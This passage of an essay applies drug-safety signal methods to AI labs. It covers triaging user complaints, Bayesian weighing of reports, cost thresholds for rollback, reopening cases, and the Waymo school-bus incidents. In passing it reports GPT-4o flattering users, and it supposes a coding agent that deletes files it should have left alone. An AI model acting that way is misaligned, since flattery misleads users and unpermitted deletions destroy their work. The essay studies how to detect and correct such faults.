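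That timetable is far too slow for software. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within four days of releasing it. But the guideline also has an urgent route. A drug company has three working days to notify regulators once it establishes that a problem can't wait, and it may have to protect patients before the assessment is finished. The Agency asks companies not to use this route for less urgent problems, so that it doesn't become overwhelmed.

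### Eight steps from report to fix

A lab could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. Record the report with the software version, settings, time and place, and keep the person's own words. For a chatbot, add the server that answered. Log every later decision with its date and reasons.
2. Merge duplicates. Join reports of the same event, and mark those that may repeat a public post.
3. Try to reproduce the fault with the version and settings that the person used.
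4. Count occurrences in the logs, including those that nobody reported.
5. Split the count by slice, such as release, city or setting.
6. Rank the signal against the others that are waiting.
7. Act, in proportion to the evidence and the possible harm.
8. Check that the fix worked, using a measure that doesn't depend on complaints.

The order is flexible. If a report describes a car driving towards a child, the company may have to act before it tries to reproduce the fault.

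A fault is easier to reproduce if staff use the same product as the public. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build of Claude Code, because differences between builds helped hide a bug in 2026. It also had its models review the code change that caused the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. A lab could therefore ask a capable model to search recent changes for a possible cause while engineers try to reproduce the reported fault.

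To test whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors check whether the reaction disappears when the patient stops the drug (*dechallenge*) and returns when the patient starts it again (*rechallenge*). Restarting a drug can be dangerous, but engineers can safely switch a suspect change off and on in a test environment.

A lab needs a narrow definition of the fault before it starts counting cases. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator asking a COVID-19 vaccine maker to look for a rare inflammatory syndrome and to include related conditions such as sepsis. Sepsis is at least 150 times as common as the syndrome, so nobody could interpret the result. A lab would make the same mistake if it investigated invented version numbers by counting every factual error.

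### Which signals deserve attention first?

*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined 172 signals that the European committee had assessed. The committee changed the drug's official information after 101 of them and closed the other 71 without action.

The committee changed the information for 73% of signals that had a plausible mechanism and 39% of those that didn't. It also changed the information for 18 of the 20 signals supported by at least three kinds of source, such as case reports, clinical studies and laboratory work. Signals about serious reactions or newer drugs were also more likely to lead to a change, once the researchers had adjusted for the other features. Disproportionate reporting, which statistical screening relies on, made no clear difference. Individual case reports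 were the only evidence for 43% of the signals that led to a change.

These results show which signals persuaded the committee, and those may not be the ones that were real. Its members look for mechanisms and multiple sources, so signals with those features would do well even if they were no more likely to be real. The results still suggest that a lab should move a complaint up its list if it fits a recent change, or if logs, tests and users all point to the same problem. Complaints about Claude jumped on the day in August 2025 when Anthropic changed how it spread work across its servers, and ranking complaints this way would have prompted someone to check that change.

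*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes limiting the workload by ranking the signals and investigating a fixed number from the top. This suits a small team, but in a week with many signals it could leave a dangerous fault just below the cutoff. A lab that uses this method should also investigate every report of possible serious injury, whatever its rank. The European guideline also allows special attention for signals that could cause public concern. Publicity is a good reason for a lab to reply sooner, but a fault isn't more likely to be real because more people have shared a post about it.

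### How much can three reports prove?

Bayes' rule shows how far a few reports should change a lab's mind. It is simplest to write the probability as odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × likelihood ratio of each report

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a report is if the fault is real than if it isn't. Suppose that one in 20 suspicions of this kind turns out to be right, so the odds start at 1 to 19, or 5%. Three people then send independent reports, each four times likelier if the fault is real:

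(1/19) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/19, a probability of 64/83 ≈ 77%

If all three copied one post, together they provide only as much evidence as one report:

(1/19) × 4 = 4/19, a probability of 4/23 ≈ 17%

Many real cases fall in between. Someone who notices a fault after reading a post about it provides some new evidence, but less than someone who had never heard of it. If the second and third reports have a ratio of 1.5 each, the probability is about 32%, so it is worth an hour to check whether the reports describe separate events and whether each contains details that weren't in the post.

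The likelihood ratio also depends on how often people make the same complaint when nothing is wrong. Suppose a lab normally gets one such complaint a week and would get four if the fault were real. If it gets three this week, the ratio for all three together, using the Poisson model for rare events, is:

4³ × e^−(4 − 1) ≈ 3.2

This raises the probability from 5% to only about 14%. The second factor is there because the lab should have expected even more complaints if the fault were real. But if the lab normally gets one such complaint every 20 weeks, and would get four in that time if the fault were real, three in one week are much stronger evidence:

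4³ × e^−(0.2 − 0.05) ≈ 55

The probability is now about 74%. A lab therefore needs a record of how many complaints it usually gets before it can tell whether three is a lot.

Failed attempts to reproduce a fault lower the probability that it is real, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose the lab starts at 77% and makes ten attempts without seeing the fault. If a real fault would appear in one attempt out of four, the probability falls to 16%. If it would appear in one out of 100, the probability falls only to 75%. Ten clean attempts therefore count much more against a report of constant flattery than against a report of an occasional bug.

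### What does it cost to wait?

A lab can't decide what to do from the probability alone. Suppose a lab releases a new version of a coding agent that runs a million sessions a day. The next day, three users report that it deleted files it should have left alone. If the fault is real, it occurs in one session in 20,000 and costs the user $2,000 in lost work each time, so the harm is $100,000 a day.

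The lab has four options, and in each case it fixes the fault at the end if it is real:

- It can wait a week for more reports. To be generous to this option, assume that they settle the question for free.
- It can investigate at once, which takes three days and costs $15,000.
- It can investigate and meanwhile make the agent ask before deleting anything. This prevents only 60% of the harm, because some users approve requests without reading them, and the interruptions cost users $20,000 a day.
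- It can investigate and meanwhile roll back the release. This prevents all the harm, but users lose improvements worth $40,000 a day.

If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, the expected costs are:

| Option | Expected cost | *p* = 5% | *p* = 17% | *p* = 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $700,000 × *p* | $35,000 | $122,000 | $540,000 |
| Investigate | $15,000 + $300,000 × *p* | $30,000 | $67,000 | $246,000 |
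| Ask before deleting | $75,000 + $120,000 × *p* | $81,000 | $96,000 | $168,000 |
| Roll back | $135,000 | $135,000 | $135,000 | $135,000 |

If the three users copied one post, the lab should investigate and leave the release in place. If their reports are independent, it should roll back. Investigating becomes better than waiting when the probability of a shared fault reaches about 4%. Asking before deleting becomes worthwhile at 33%, and rolling back at 50%.

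If each failure did 100 times as much harm, all three thresholds would be 100 times lower, and the lab should roll back at a probability of 0.5%. The thresholds are higher when the harm is reversible. If users could restore their files from a backup for $100, waiting would be the cheapest option unless the probability was above 75%.

If the agent ran two million sessions a day, both the harm and the cost to users of a rollback would double, so the threshold for rolling back would stay at 50%. Investigating would still cost $15,000, so the threshold for investigating would fall to about 2%. A large fleet is therefore a strong reason to investigate early, but not by itself a reason to withdraw a release sooner.

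A lab could use thresholds like these as a starting point:

| Action | Cost if the report is wrong | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log the report and look for similar ones | Minutes of staff time | None, if the report is specific |
| Investigate | Days of staff time | A few percent, or less if the harm could be severe |
| Restrict one feature, place or setting | Some users lose something for a while | About one in three for harm that money can repair, and far less if someone could be hurt |
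| Roll back a release or suspend a service | Everyone loses the improvements, and old faults may return | About even for harm that money can repair, and far less if someone could die |
| Retrain the model | Weeks of work, and perhaps new faults | A confirmed cause |

A lab can also combine a quick partial fix with a slower complete one, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling the model back.

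### Who decides, and when does a closed case reopen?

The invented example weighs all losses equally, no matter who bears them. A real company loses revenue when it suspends a service, but users or bystanders suffer most of the harm if it leaves a faulty one running. The team that built a release also has a reason to hope the complaints are wrong. So it makes sense to let the engineer on duty restrict a feature immediately, but to have someone who wasn't responsible for shipping a suspect release decide whether to keep it running.

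A lab could copy two rules from the European drug system. When a signal concerns several reviewers, any one of them can send it to the committee. A reviewer who decides not to must give reasons, which the European Medicines Agency shares with the drug companies. Under similar rules in a lab, one worried reviewer could open a case, and nobody could close one without a written explanation.

Closing a case doesn't mean that the fault isn't real. The guideline defines a refuted signal as one where nobody can establish a causal link "at that point in time". Reviewers can decline to look again if there is no "substantial new evidence". That is a reasonable rule for drugs, because a pill taken next year will contain the same substance. A fleet's software may change next week, so a lab should also reopen a case when:

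- a new release changes the part of the system under suspicion
- the fault appears in a new city, product or group of users
- someone supplies an example that engineers can reproduce
- the fault occurs after the date of the supposed fix

Waymo's school-bus case met the last of these conditions, and that led to NHTSA's recall query. Staff who reopen a case should look for new causes as well as a failed fix, since a remote agent's wrong answer led to one of Waymo's later incidents.

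A lab should decide what would count as a successful fix before it releases one. Suppose a car mishandled one encounter in 1,000, and the company wants to show that its update has made the fault at least ten times rarer. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If it picks the test period after seeing the results, it can stop counting after a lucky month. A lab can also release the fix to part of the fleet first and compare those units with the rest.

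### Should a lab act on reports that would be "bad if true"?

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Nathan Matias, who runs a research group on technology and the public at Cornell, think companies and governments demand too much proof before acting. According to the University of Cambridge, their proposals in *Science* in 2025 included a system of "minimum viable evidence", in which panels of experts or affected people decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy. The panels would require less evidence when a company obstructs research and hides its own safety tests. Researchers would also test remedies while still gathering evidence of harm.

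Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* proposes a public list of harms that would be serious if they were real. People could log severe incidents before anyone had confirmed them, and each possible harm would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived. The list could be particularly useful for products that behave differently for each user, because a researcher who can't reproduce a complaint may just have had a different experience. It is also meant to stop people from jumping to conclusions after a single study.

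A lab could easily keep such a list internally, because adding an item only commits staff to checking it. It could also adopt the rule about obstruction. If engineers can't rule out a dangerous fault because the lab kept no logs, the lab should be more willing to act, since otherwise it would benefit from not keeping them.

The opposing worry is that a company that reacts to every alarming story will spend its time on false alarms. Serradell and colleagues, who work for vaccine makers, describe a costly example. European regulators told manufacturers to look for new problems by checking whether the number of reported reactions exceeded the number they would expect anyway. The companies did this at least monthly for a year, while constant news coverage encouraged people to report. Serradell and colleagues write that the comparisons uncovered no new safety concern, though they helped to examine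 signals from other sources. The companies had a reason to call the work unproductive because they had to pay for it, but its failure to find anything new is still informative.

*New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* reports a similar lack of results. Its search of the medical database PubMed found no study that confirmed any of 56 suspected drug reactions, and one study that found no link for one of them. Most of the signals may have been false, or hardly anyone may have checked them, which is Orben and Matias's complaint.

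Acting on complaints can also mean tuning a product to its loudest users. In February 2026, some Claude Code users told Anthropic that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic responded in March by lowering the default effort, which led other users to complain that Claude was less intelligent. Both groups were probably right about their own sessions. A narrower fix for the occasional very long waits might have satisfied the first group without affecting the second.

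Much of this disagreement goes away if a lab uses complaints to decide what to investigate, and measurements across all its users to decide what to change. Investigating a report takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even when the fault is unlikely to be real, and most of what a "bad if true" list requires is investigation. The hard cases are suspected faults that could kill someone. If a lab suspends a service whenever such a fault has a 5% chance of being real, about 19 out of 20 suspensions will be unnecessary. That may still be the right policy, but people will lose patience with it unless each suspension is small.

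### When should an operator stand down?

Waymo and Austin's school district disagreed about this kind of suspension. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. NHTSA's Topka asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to, but didn't tell it to stop. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment". Atlanta's schools made a similar request, according to Blad, and told their bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop.

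In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down when there is proof that its cars keep breaking a traffic law, and whether people outside the company should take part in the decision.

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended its record in a statement quoted by Axios, saying its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that is right, taking the cars off the road could put some pedestrians in more danger, because human drivers would take over many of the trips. One of Koopman's readers argued more generally that driverless cars that are much safer overall could still save many lives, even if they are worse in a few rare situations.

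This is a good argument against banning the cars, but it doesn't justify leaving them unchanged. Koopman points out that Waymo could have added safety drivers or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. Either measure would have kept most of the benefit for pedestrians. It is more useful to compare Waymo's cars with and without such a measure than to compare them with human drivers.

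The figure for pedestrians also covers all kinds of driving, so it can't show how the cars behave around school buses. Peña said the cars were better than human drivers around school buses too, while Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Neither has published how many times the cars encountered stopped buses, which would settle the question.

Koopman also argues that a person who passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is a little unfair because a fleet drives far more than one person does, and a penalty system would have to allow for that. But states take licences away partly because repeated violations predict more of them, and that reasoning applies well to a fleet because its cars all run the same policy.

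The district demanded that Waymo stay off the road until it could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law, but no amount of testing can guarantee that. California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving is more workable because it lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo continued to carry passengers on city streets and to test its cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it could gather evidence about a fix without sending driverless cars towards road workers.

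Waymo could have done something similar in Austin by using safety drivers during school-bus hours. The case for this was strong by December 2025, because the violations had continued after the update and the possible victims were children. It would have cost far less than suspending the whole service.

### Should testers' impressions be able to block a release?

An expert tester's feeling that a new model is "slightly off" is also weak anecdotal evidence, but the lab gets it before any user is at risk. OpenAI overruled such testers and released a model that flattered users. It later committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence, even when its measurements look good.

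Giving testers a simple veto would probably stop too many good releases. Suppose 10% of releases have a serious behavioral fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of those and 30% of the others. Out of 100 releases, they would object to 8 bad ones and 27 good ones. A model can feel wrong just because it is unfamiliar, and a few testers' tastes may differ from those of millions of users.

But an objection in this example still raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 23%, which is more than enough to justify a delay of a few days. In that time, the lab could ask the testers for specific examples and build a quick test around them. It could also show other staff answers from the old and new models without saying which is which. If they can pick out the new model and describe the same problem, the concern is more than one person's impression. The lab should then release the model only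 if someone can explain in writing why the problem is acceptable. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes no deadline that would have made such a delay a problem.

### What should a lab tell the people who report?

A company that can't reproduce a fault should say so, without suggesting that the user imagined it. Matias told the University of Cambridge that "we gain nothing when people are told to mistrust their lived experience" while nobody is collecting the evidence. Some Claude Code users felt dismissed this way in 2026, when Anthropic explained only part of what they were seeing.

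In its first reply, the lab should tell the person what it has and hasn't checked, what information would help, such as a conversation ID, and which recent changes could be relevant. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. Users who complained had no way to know what had changed.

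People should also hear how the case ended. When Anthropic published its explanation in April 2026, it also reset usage limits for all subscribers, so no one had to prove that the bugs had affected them. The European Medicines Agency publishes a running list of every signal its committee has discussed, so a doctor who reported a reaction can check whether the committee discussed it.

Publishing an open case can cause stimulated reporting, but a lab can limit its effect by first counting how often the fault appears in its logs. Publicity can't have affected that baseline, and the lab can use the extra reports as further examples of the fault.
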